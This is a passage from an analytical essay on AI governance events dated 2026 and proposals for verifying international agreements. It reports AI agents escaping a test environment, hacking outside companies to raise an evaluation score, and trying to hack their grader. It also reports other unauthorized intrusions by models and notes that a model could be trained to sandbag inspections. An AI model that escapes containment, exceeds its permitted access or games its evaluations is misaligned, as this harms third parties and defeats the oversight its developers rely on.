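Anthropic's policy had no capability threshold for cyber operations, so the company used its own judgement in deciding on the restriction. What happened next was still close to its original plan to protect its own model and use what it had learned to get others to act.

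On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models. Seventeen months later he signed an order that brought back government review in voluntary form, a reversal that PPC Land (2026) described as a full circle. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) attributes the change partly to Mythos and adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had increased concern in Washington.

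An earlier draft of the order asked companies to give the government 90 days of access to an advanced model before releasing it. The White House abandoned that draft after companies complained of overregulation. About two weeks later, on 2 June, Trump signed an order that asks for 30 days of access and forbids federal agencies from requiring a licence or advance approval for an AI product.

The lost 60 days matter more for some dangers than for others. Testers can learn a good deal within a month by trying a model on real software. But the laboratory work in the 2025 trial of novices took eight weeks, so a similar trial would fit within 90 days and not 30.

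The order put its firmest duties on the government itself. Agencies had 30 days to take steps to secure military and civilian networks, and 60 days to design a classified test for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models meet that threshold. This answers one complaint about company frameworks, that developers judge their own models. However, because the threshold is classified, other governments cannot adopt it as a public standard, and outsiders cannot tell if officials change it.

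By early August Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had joined the testing arrangement, according to Goryachev (2026), who writes a personal blog. Goryachev says that in return the companies got, among other things, protection for their intellectual property and a say in setting the threshold.

The government also used compulsory powers. Anthropic had to suspend its next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Fortune reported in July that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, because officials found that it had similar capabilities. This is the strongest evidence in the cyber sequence for the idea behind thresholds, because officials treated two competing companies alike based on what their models could do, and neither could gain by ignoring the rule. But the government had not published the rule in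 advance, and export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, so fear of foreign rivals may explain the restrictions as well as fear of the models.

In June a group of intelligence agencies warned about AI-driven attacks on advanced systems: "The timeline is not years, it is months" (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and more than 100 other companies published an open letter calling for "collective action". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) shows that they mainly meant action by defenders, such as hospitals and water plants, which would have only months to prepare. Such action is easier for AI companies to support than a limit on their own models, and some of them sell the tools that defenders would use.

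On 1 September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities, the higher of the two levels in the company's own framework. It planned to release the model widely but to limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The threshold led OpenAI to adopt this safeguard unilaterally.

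### Agents that attacked other companies

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small, so this was a warning incident in the strict sense.

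METR published an investigation on 26 August. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) draws on it to describe a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed individual agents for the group's success, and tried to hack the program grading them. OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR and admitted in it that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

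Sam Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He had long favoured fast development, but he now told a podcast that companies might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt to new capabilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, writing in a blog post that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

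On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Pachocki, Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools for a coordinated slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

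This was a limited request, and Mowshowitz, who endorsed it, pointed out that it did not call for any immediate change of pace. *Fortune* found the wording careful and slightly vague. The July incident probably drew attention to an existing campaign, since the letter was more about automated AI research than escaping agents, and a thousand signatures take time to gather.

Even so, the letter was a step towards common knowledge, which people could not reach by worrying in private. An employee of one company could now see that senior people at its rivals were worried, and that they knew the same about one another. But the letter did not bind any company, and a chief executive who signs as an individual can still release the next model on schedule.

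Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and the OpenAI incident had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked every frontier developer to behave as if the incident had happened to it.

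The essay proposed three steps:

- Each company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning stronger ones. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. This is an argument for waiting until models are close to dangerous, but waiting that long leaves little time to act.

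Altman and Elon Musk backed the call within two days, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported it. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement between competitors but noted that other forces were still pushing them to go faster. Supporting a slowdown in general terms requires little of a company. None of the four could be sure how much delay the others would accept, or who would slow down first.

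### The White House accord

On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

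Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and in use. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
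3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord allows for later laws but creates no legal duty. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves.

The July incident and similar ones clearly shaped the text, and the demand that models not hack other systems reads as a direct response to them. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other people's systems without authorization, and Meta had also reported an incident. However, the four layers do not specify which capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards or call for any company to slow down.

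The accord is weaker in one respect than the commitments that five of its six companies made in Seoul in 2024. They promised then not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. In September 2026, with much better evidence of danger, they promised to monitor, audit and repair. The outside auditor and the board committee are useful additions, because the Seoul text left each company to judge itself. But the accord does not say what happens if the auditor finds a problem that the company can't fix.

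The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei called it "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks treated it as finished and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu summarized the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, a second internal team would have helped only if executives had listened to it, and the outside auditor and the board committee matter more.

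### What competitors may lawfully agree

Amodei wrote that some of the most useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The obstacle is competition law, which in the United States includes the Sherman Act's ban on agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn a plain agreement between competitors to restrict output without weighing its benefits. If three developers agreed to release nothing stronger than their current models until next summer, customers would be left with weaker products, and the companies would stop competing to offer better ones. Executives can go to prison for the most blatant violations, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

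A concern for safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. A society of American engineers banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). It held that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so competitors could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition was harmful.

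European law is even more specific, listing agreements that limit "technical development" among those it prohibits. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. AI developers would have a better case, since their agreement would aim to make the product safer, and European law allows restrictive agreements whose benefits meet certain conditions. But few general counsels would want their company to be the first to test that argument.

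Competitors can still lawfully share safety research, write technical standards and use the same auditors, as long as the arrangement is not a cover for something else. Any company can also slow down on its own. And companies can jointly ask the government for a law that would restrict them all, because American courts protect joint lobbying even when its aim is to reduce competition. "Pacing the Frontier" is an example of such lobbying.

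Encouragement from officials does not exempt companies from competition law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies that had propped up petrol prices could not excuse themselves by showing that government officials had known and gone along. A pacing agreement signed at the White House would therefore have needed a legal basis as well as the president's approval. One possible basis is the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence against competition claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment. But Congress designed this power mostly to increase production, and an agreement to produce less would stretch that purpose.

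Competition law therefore helps explain why the accord sets no limit on pace, but not why it has other gaps. The companies could lawfully have promised that each would publish its auditor's conclusions, for example, or would tell the government as soon as a model crossed one of its thresholds.

### Proposals for a law

A statute would remove the legal problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. It would also make it much harder for a rival to gain by dropping out.

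Some proposals were already circulating. In the week of the June order, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones (Khan, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had also drafted a bill called the Great American AI Act.

Amodei went further in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 30 November, with an early outline for legislation. Its five principles are compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and powers to pace the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

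Suppose a developer produces a much stronger model every 180 days and cannot make progress on the next model without the latest one. A wait of 60 to 90 days would then lengthen each cycle by a third to a half. The slowdown would be smaller in practice, because work could continue with the older model. Anthropic's voluntary version of the rule is a 14-day wait, which would lengthen each cycle by about 8 percent. The difference between 14 days and 60 or more roughly indicates how much longer a company may be willing to wait when its competitors have to wait too.

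Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a charge he had made against Anthropic before. Trump's stated views are a bigger obstacle. He had said that the companies should police themselves, and his June order forbids agencies to require licences. Congress can override an executive order, but a power to block training is very close to the licensing that this one forbids.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses, which would require the support of many Republicans.

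Congressional committees can issue subpoenas without the president's signature, so they may be able to force companies to hand over internal evidence about dangerous capabilities well before any law passes. That could help with belief, the third step in the theory, even without agreement on a law. Rules on disclosure and outside testing seem to have better prospects than a speed limit, because the companies have already accepted weaker versions of them.

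### A weakness in encryption

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, so they had always been there. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and did not publish their methods or name the algorithms.

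The government had already acted on 2 December, when the White House's cyber office, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) said in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to resist a future quantum computer. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI that day in supporting a faster move. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies did too.

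This is the quickest and broadest joint response of the year, and several things made it easy. Governments employ mathematicians who can examine a claimed weakness without relying on the company. Britain's cybersecurity agency, for instance, confirmed after an American briefing that the discovery was new and valid. Anyone who has a complete attack on a code can easily check it by running it to see whether it recovers the key. Attacks that only speed up code-breaking are harder to assess, but experts can still work through the argument.

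The new algorithms were also already available as a remedy. They rely on different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect them. Trump had ordered agencies in June to finish moving to them by 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The AI discoveries accelerated a plan that quantum computers had already prompted. Delegates also completed the 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents quickly because they had guidelines to start from.

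Incentives helped even more. A company that replaces weak encryption protects its own secrets and customers, whereas most of the benefit of holding back a model goes to other people. If upgrading costs a company 1 and saves it 3, it should upgrade whatever its rivals do. Companies still need to coordinate somewhat, because both ends of a connection must support the new method, but nobody gains by holding out. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

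One promise in their statement comes closer to a joint safeguard on AI. The two companies, which are direct competitors, are both strengthening the protections on their commercial and internal models so that the models will not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They gave no details, so outsiders cannot yet tell how strict the protections are.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) described how the secrecy left experts to guess which algorithms were at risk. The head of Cloudflare advised people to assume that the two main kinds of encryption on the web were affected, while a former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' view that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Soghoian worried that panic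 would lead to a rushed and disruptive upgrade, and noted that many cryptographers distrust the NSA, which had been the most useful source of technical information. The agencies' word was enough for large companies with their own contacts in government, but less convincing to everyone else.

Upgrading also cannot protect data that someone has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read it later.

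### Why biology went differently

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each found that a model had come near a biological threshold or could not be shown to be below it, and the companies responded separately.

| Case | What others could check | Trigger | Joint response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber capabilities | Working attacks on real software | A demonstrated ability, with no threshold in Anthropic's policy | Up to 30 days of government testing before release | Voluntary, though export controls held back some models |
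| Agents out of bounds | Break-ins at outside companies | An incident | Four layers of control and regular meetings | None |
| Cryptography | Mathematics that state agencies could examine | Discoveries during testing | A faster move to new encryption, and safeguards against new attacks | Voluntary for companies |
| Biology, 2025 | Ambiguous test results | Models close to a threshold | Little beyond similar safeguards that companies adopted separately | None specific to these findings |

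Biology was the only one of the four cases in which formal thresholds were central from the start, and it produced the least joint action. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it appears, because the three developers could each take their precautions without the others and so had less need of an agreement. An agreement could still have added safeguards at the companies that had not acted.

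Biological risks were also harder to demonstrate safely, because nobody can fix the human body's weaknesses before revealing them, as developers can with software flaws. No AI-assisted biological attack had occurred, and the best trial found no clear benefit to novices, so a sceptical official had good reasons to wait. The White House accord eventually included biological risks in the first of its four layers, but as part of a response to agents that hacked computers.

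### Did the theory work late?

One reading of 2026 is that the theory was right but early, because models had not yet been dangerous enough to convince anyone. In February, Anthropic concluded that the hoped-for consensus had mostly not come about. Two months later it had a model whose capabilities were hard to dismiss. It held the model back and showed what it could do. The administration, which had abolished government review, then brought back a version of it. By December the main American developers had accepted pre-release testing and outside audits, and their leaders were asking for a slower pace.

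The cyber sequence fits this account well, except for the role of thresholds. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for the capability that prompted the government to act. OpenAI's did, but the company did not announce that Astra had reached it until three months after the June order. Anthropic declared its threshold for automated research met on 10 November, six weeks after the accord. If formal declarations that a threshold had been crossed had driven joint action, they should have come before it.

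Incidents and politics explain the accord's details better than the companies' published thresholds do. Its wording closely follows the summer's break-ins. The testing period fell from 90 days to 30 after the industry complained. Trump gathered the executives five weeks before midterm elections in which AI had become an issue, and the accord let him claim that the industry could govern itself. An incident alone might have produced the same page of promises even if no company had ever published a threshold.

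Thresholds may still have helped indirectly. They gave companies a reason to hire people who look for dangerous abilities before release, and such testing found the weaknesses in encryption. The June order's "covered frontier models" are effectively defined by a capability threshold, so officials had adopted the idea even though they weren't responding to a company crossing one. But the tests that thresholds depend on can themselves be dangerous, as when the OpenAI agents escaped during a cybersecurity evaluation.

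On either reading, the companies gave up little by acting jointly. They accepted a month of government testing, controls that resemble what several of them had already promised, and an upgrade that protects their own systems. The restraints that set them back most came from outside these joint commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic made their own decisions, OpenAI to pause training and Anthropic to delay its next model, and export controls forced the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Evident danger did lead to joint action in 2026, but only where each company could take part without giving up much of its competitive position. The compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days in Amodei's outline would require a larger sacrifice, and Congress has not yet voted on it.

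## From alarm to agreements between states, and whether they can be kept

An American law that slowed AI development would not bind Moonshot or any other Chinese company. Opponents of such a law rely heavily on this fact, so much depends on what the United States and China can agree to. In late September 2026, a few days before the White House accord, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

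### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI after a 2023 summit in San Francisco, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). In November 2024 the two countries' leaders affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI. Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also lead the two countries' trade negotiations, held the first round in September, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

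A near miss may have helped. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, relays a CNN report that an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran, and American forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst rechecked the intelligence report. CNN published the story two days before He and Bessent met. The timing suggests a link, but neither government has connected the incident to the meeting, and Trump and Xi had agreed to talks months earlier.

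The White House and Chinese government announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are a few sentences long and almost identical. Both promised a channel for incidents and a dialogue. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said it would next meet "by November", while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue" and said it would next meet "in November". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese government kept calling it AI, as did the state news agency in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

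This would matter in a treaty, though it hardly matters in conversation. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to avoid an obligation could argue that the treaty did not yet apply to any existing system.

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. As of 17 November, they had not announced who would staff the channel or what either side must do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Bessent gave some idea of the scope in September, when he told CNBC that he wanted protocols for runaway agents and for non-state groups, including those operating in cyberspace (Hong Kong Economic Journal, *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*).

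The Chinese side seems to have had a fuller list of questions. *中美11月人工智能對話谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, cites a person close to the negotiations as saying that the two sides would have to settle what counts as a major risk, which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control, which incidents a government must report, how fast, and what happens if it doesn't. Huxiu adds that they had not settled who decides whether a threat is serious enough, and describes the channel as still a concept. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese television that he understood it was already running. Both may be right, since the channel could be open before the two sides have agreed when to use it.

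It is unclear whether the November session took place. On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), says Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but mentions neither a dialogue session nor the alert channel. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as set for November.

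Bessent did report one result, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). In the same interview he put it more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks out and destroys one truck on its own would break the first promise but probably not the second. The official Chinese account includes neither version, and by 28 November neither side had explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

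### Talking, warning and accepting limits

A dialogue requires very little of either government and no verification. Its value is in the later cooperation it makes possible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with sharing technical information that reveals no sensitive details, such as how to run a particular test. If both countries tested their models in the same way, they could at least understand each other's results.

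When a government warns another that an unreleased model has escaped and is breaking into foreign networks, it also reveals that it has such a model. It has to admit fault while the facts are still uncertain, and the other government has to believe that the attack is an accident. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that without shared criteria for giving notice and responding to it, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

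Governments also cannot warn each other about incidents they don't know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into parts of an Australian Medicare statistics system that were closed to the public. The Australian government did not learn of this until September. If the system had been Chinese, Washington could not have used a hotline to warn Beijing that summer unless OpenAI had told Washington. A channel between states therefore needs domestic rules that make companies report incidents quickly, such as the 72-hour deadline in New York's RAISE Act.

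The channel is supposed to carry news of things that have already gone wrong. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin commentary, wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. A smaller step would be for each government to notify the other when a model crosses a capability threshold. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1988, when they agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before testing a long-range ballistic missile. The agreement gave each side less reason to mistake a test for an attack, though neither gave up any missiles. Notice that a model had crossed a threshold would give the other government some time to prepare its defences.

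A commitment to accept limits is different because a country that keeps it may lose something if the other cheats. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons sets a limit, and so does the promise about military operations, if China understands it as Bessent does. Neither restricts which AI models companies may build.

### The British and UN proposals

Britain wants a wider group of countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for this on 30 November 2026 and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

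The G20 is a sensible place to try, because it includes the United States, China, India and the European Union, and is small enough to negotiate in one room. But it works by consensus and its declarations have no legal force. China should find it easy to endorse human control, since Xi used nearly the same words in Shenzhen. Independent checks would be harder, because countries would have to agree on who may inspect Chinese and American laboratories. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so Britain may ask other countries to accept checks that its own law does not yet require.

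The United Nations has a broader forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, created by the same August 2025 resolution as its scientific panel. Meetings are scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Every member state can take part, which matters to countries that have no frontier developer but would still suffer from a pandemic or a cyberattack. The Dialogue covers only non-military AI and has no power to set rules. In September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI.

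The channel, the compact and the UN dialogue would together give countries ways to talk and to warn one another, but none of them would require a country to hold back a model.

### What inspectors would have to establish

Suppose two governments agreed to such an obligation, triggered when a model crosses a capability threshold. Each would want to know whether any of the other's models had crossed the threshold and, if so, whether the other government had then done what it promised.

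The first is hard because a country's most capable model may never be released. A foreign inspector cannot simply ask for a copy, because the weights are what the rival most wants. One solution is to test the model inside a sealed facility. Both sides would agree on the tests beforehand, run them on computers that neither could tamper with, and release only the verdict. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and International Atomic Energy Agency engineers worked on a similar device for nuclear warheads, which would measure the plutonium inside and show only a green or red light.

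AI would be harder to inspect than plutonium. A government could submit a weaker model than its best, or train the model to do badly on the test. To catch a substituted model, inspectors would need to trace the tested model back to the chips that trained it. A serious test of bioweapons ability also shows the other side what the testers know about making bioweapons.

Borderline results are another problem. METR and Anthropic were on good terms and could see the same figures, but they still found it hard to agree on whether Anthropic's acceleration had reached its threshold. Two rival governments would have much more at stake.

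How easily compliance can be checked depends on what the agreement requires. Filters against misuse are the easiest to check, because anyone with an ordinary account can try to get past them. Protection of model weights is harder, because a government that shows inspectors its defences also shows them where to attack. A halt to training leaves some physical evidence. Deletion of a model is nearly impossible to verify, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and a copy would fit on a portable drive.

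For these reasons, most work on verification starts with computing power, which people can count. But unlike a capability threshold, a fixed limit on computing would permit more and more capable models as methods improve, so the parties would have to keep lowering it. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, a training run of 10²⁴ operations four years from now will achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today.

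### Ways of checking

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveys ways to check compliance. They found that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but that physical access can often take their place. For example, an inspector in a data centre may be able to find out what the chips have been computing even if the chips cannot prove it. How soon governments could verify an agreement therefore depends partly on how much intrusion they will tolerate.

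| Method | What it could detect | What it could miss | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, power records and spying | Large new data centres | What the computers are doing; small or disguised sites | Little |
| Registers of AI chips | Missing chips and unexplained purchases | Smuggled chips and older stock | The size and location of each country's computing |
| Monitors in or attached to chips | Large training runs on registered chips | Runs on unregistered chips | Possibly trade secrets, if the monitors leak |
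| Inspections of data centres | Undeclared equipment and false records | Sites nobody has declared or suspected | Layout, security and working methods |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and deliberate cheating | Projects whose staff are loyal or frightened | Staff, and whatever they know |

Chip registers are promising because few companies can make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Existing chips are harder to count. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024.

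An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. With 10,000 of them, a training run of 10²⁶ operations (the level at which California's law begins to apply) would take about nine and a half months. With 100,000, it would take 29 days. Inspectors who lost track of 10,000 chips would therefore have most of a year to find them before such a run finished, but a run on 100,000 might be over before they could arrange a visit.

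Inspectors could detect a forbidden training run by checking a small sample of registered chips. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a record of the weights they are working on, and that developers should have to show which declared training run produced each record. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly uses 1 percent of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, the chance that they include at least one used for that run is about 95 percent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This method would not detect runs on unregistered chips.

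In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND propose combining six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. If each layer had a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation, all six would miss it one time in 64. But if each layer also raised a false alarm in 2 percent of years, an innocent country would face at least one accusation in about one year out of nine, so the parties would need a calm way to investigate. Baker and colleagues caution that engineers have yet to build or stress-test some of the devices.

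Inspections work best at places a country has declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a "challenge inspection" of any suspicious site at short notice, yet in its first 25 years no member asked for one. An accusation is a serious diplomatic step, and a search that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. Routine visits to every large data centre would avoid this problem because no country would have to accuse another.

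Insiders can reveal what monitoring instruments would miss. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and had been running for about fifteen years when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. His case shows that one person can expose a large secret programme, but that this can take many years. AI projects may be easier to expose because researchers change jobs often and gossip, although those working on a state project could face prison for talking. If AI systems take over most of the research, fewer people will be in a position to blow the whistle.

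Verification can be imperfect as long as it exposes cheating quickly enough to leave the cheater worse off. Suppose a country gains 10 units a month from a violation until others discover it, and then loses 3 units a month to their retaliation for two years, or 72 in total. If they discover the violation within seven months, the country has gained at most 70 and ends up worse off. If they take eight, it has gained 80 and ends up better off. This example applies only if the others can still retaliate. The threat of retaliation would not deter a country that expected a few months of cheating to give it an unbeatable lead.

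### How an agreement could loosen or end

Few governments will agree to a halt without knowing how to get out of it. They may want to leave if the danger turns out to be exaggerated, if researchers find a way to build safe models, or if a rival cheats. An agreement needs a different provision for each case. If it has only a general right to leave, a party with a small complaint has to either tolerate the problem or destroy the whole agreement.

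A fixed end date is the simplest provision, but it can postpone the race the agreement was meant to prevent. If the stock of chips keeps tripling each year during a two-year halt, developers will have nine times as much computing power when it ends, and each will expect the others to use it at once. To reduce this risk, the parties could also limit chip production, or raise the permitted size of training runs in steps, with time to test the models in between.

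Ending the halt when AI is "safe enough" fits the purpose better, but someone has to decide when that is. If every party must agree, one country can keep the restrictions in place for its own benefit, as a country that is behind might do to gain time. If a majority can decide, it might resume dangerous work over the objections of those who understand it best. Written objectives would help, such as a given level of protection against theft or an agreed way of detecting deception in models. But as with any threshold set in advance, the parties might meet them and still be in danger.

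States have tried an escape clause for outsiders' behaviour before. In 1936 the United States, Britain and France agreed to limit new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but Japan had walked out of the talks. The treaty allowed 16-inch guns if Japan did not accept the 14-inch limit by April 1937, and Japan did not accept it. In 1938, after Japan refused to disclose what it was building, the signatories raised the size limit to 45,000 tons. The clause protected them from being outgunned, but it also let the most aggressive navy set the limits for everyone. An AI agreement with the same kind of clause would be safer if it allowed only a proportionate response, and only after the parties had tried to persuade the outsider to join.

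An AI agreement needs a notice period for withdrawal. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member can leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A training run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips would take less than three months, so the other members would have more protection if a country that gave notice had to leave its chips under inspection until the notice expired.

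### A treaty to stop superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI, is one of the most detailed proposals for a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop further progress towards superintelligence, and people could go on using existing AI. The proposal differs from an if-then commitment because Scher and his colleagues think the condition has already been met, so countries would not wait for a test to show that a model was dangerous.

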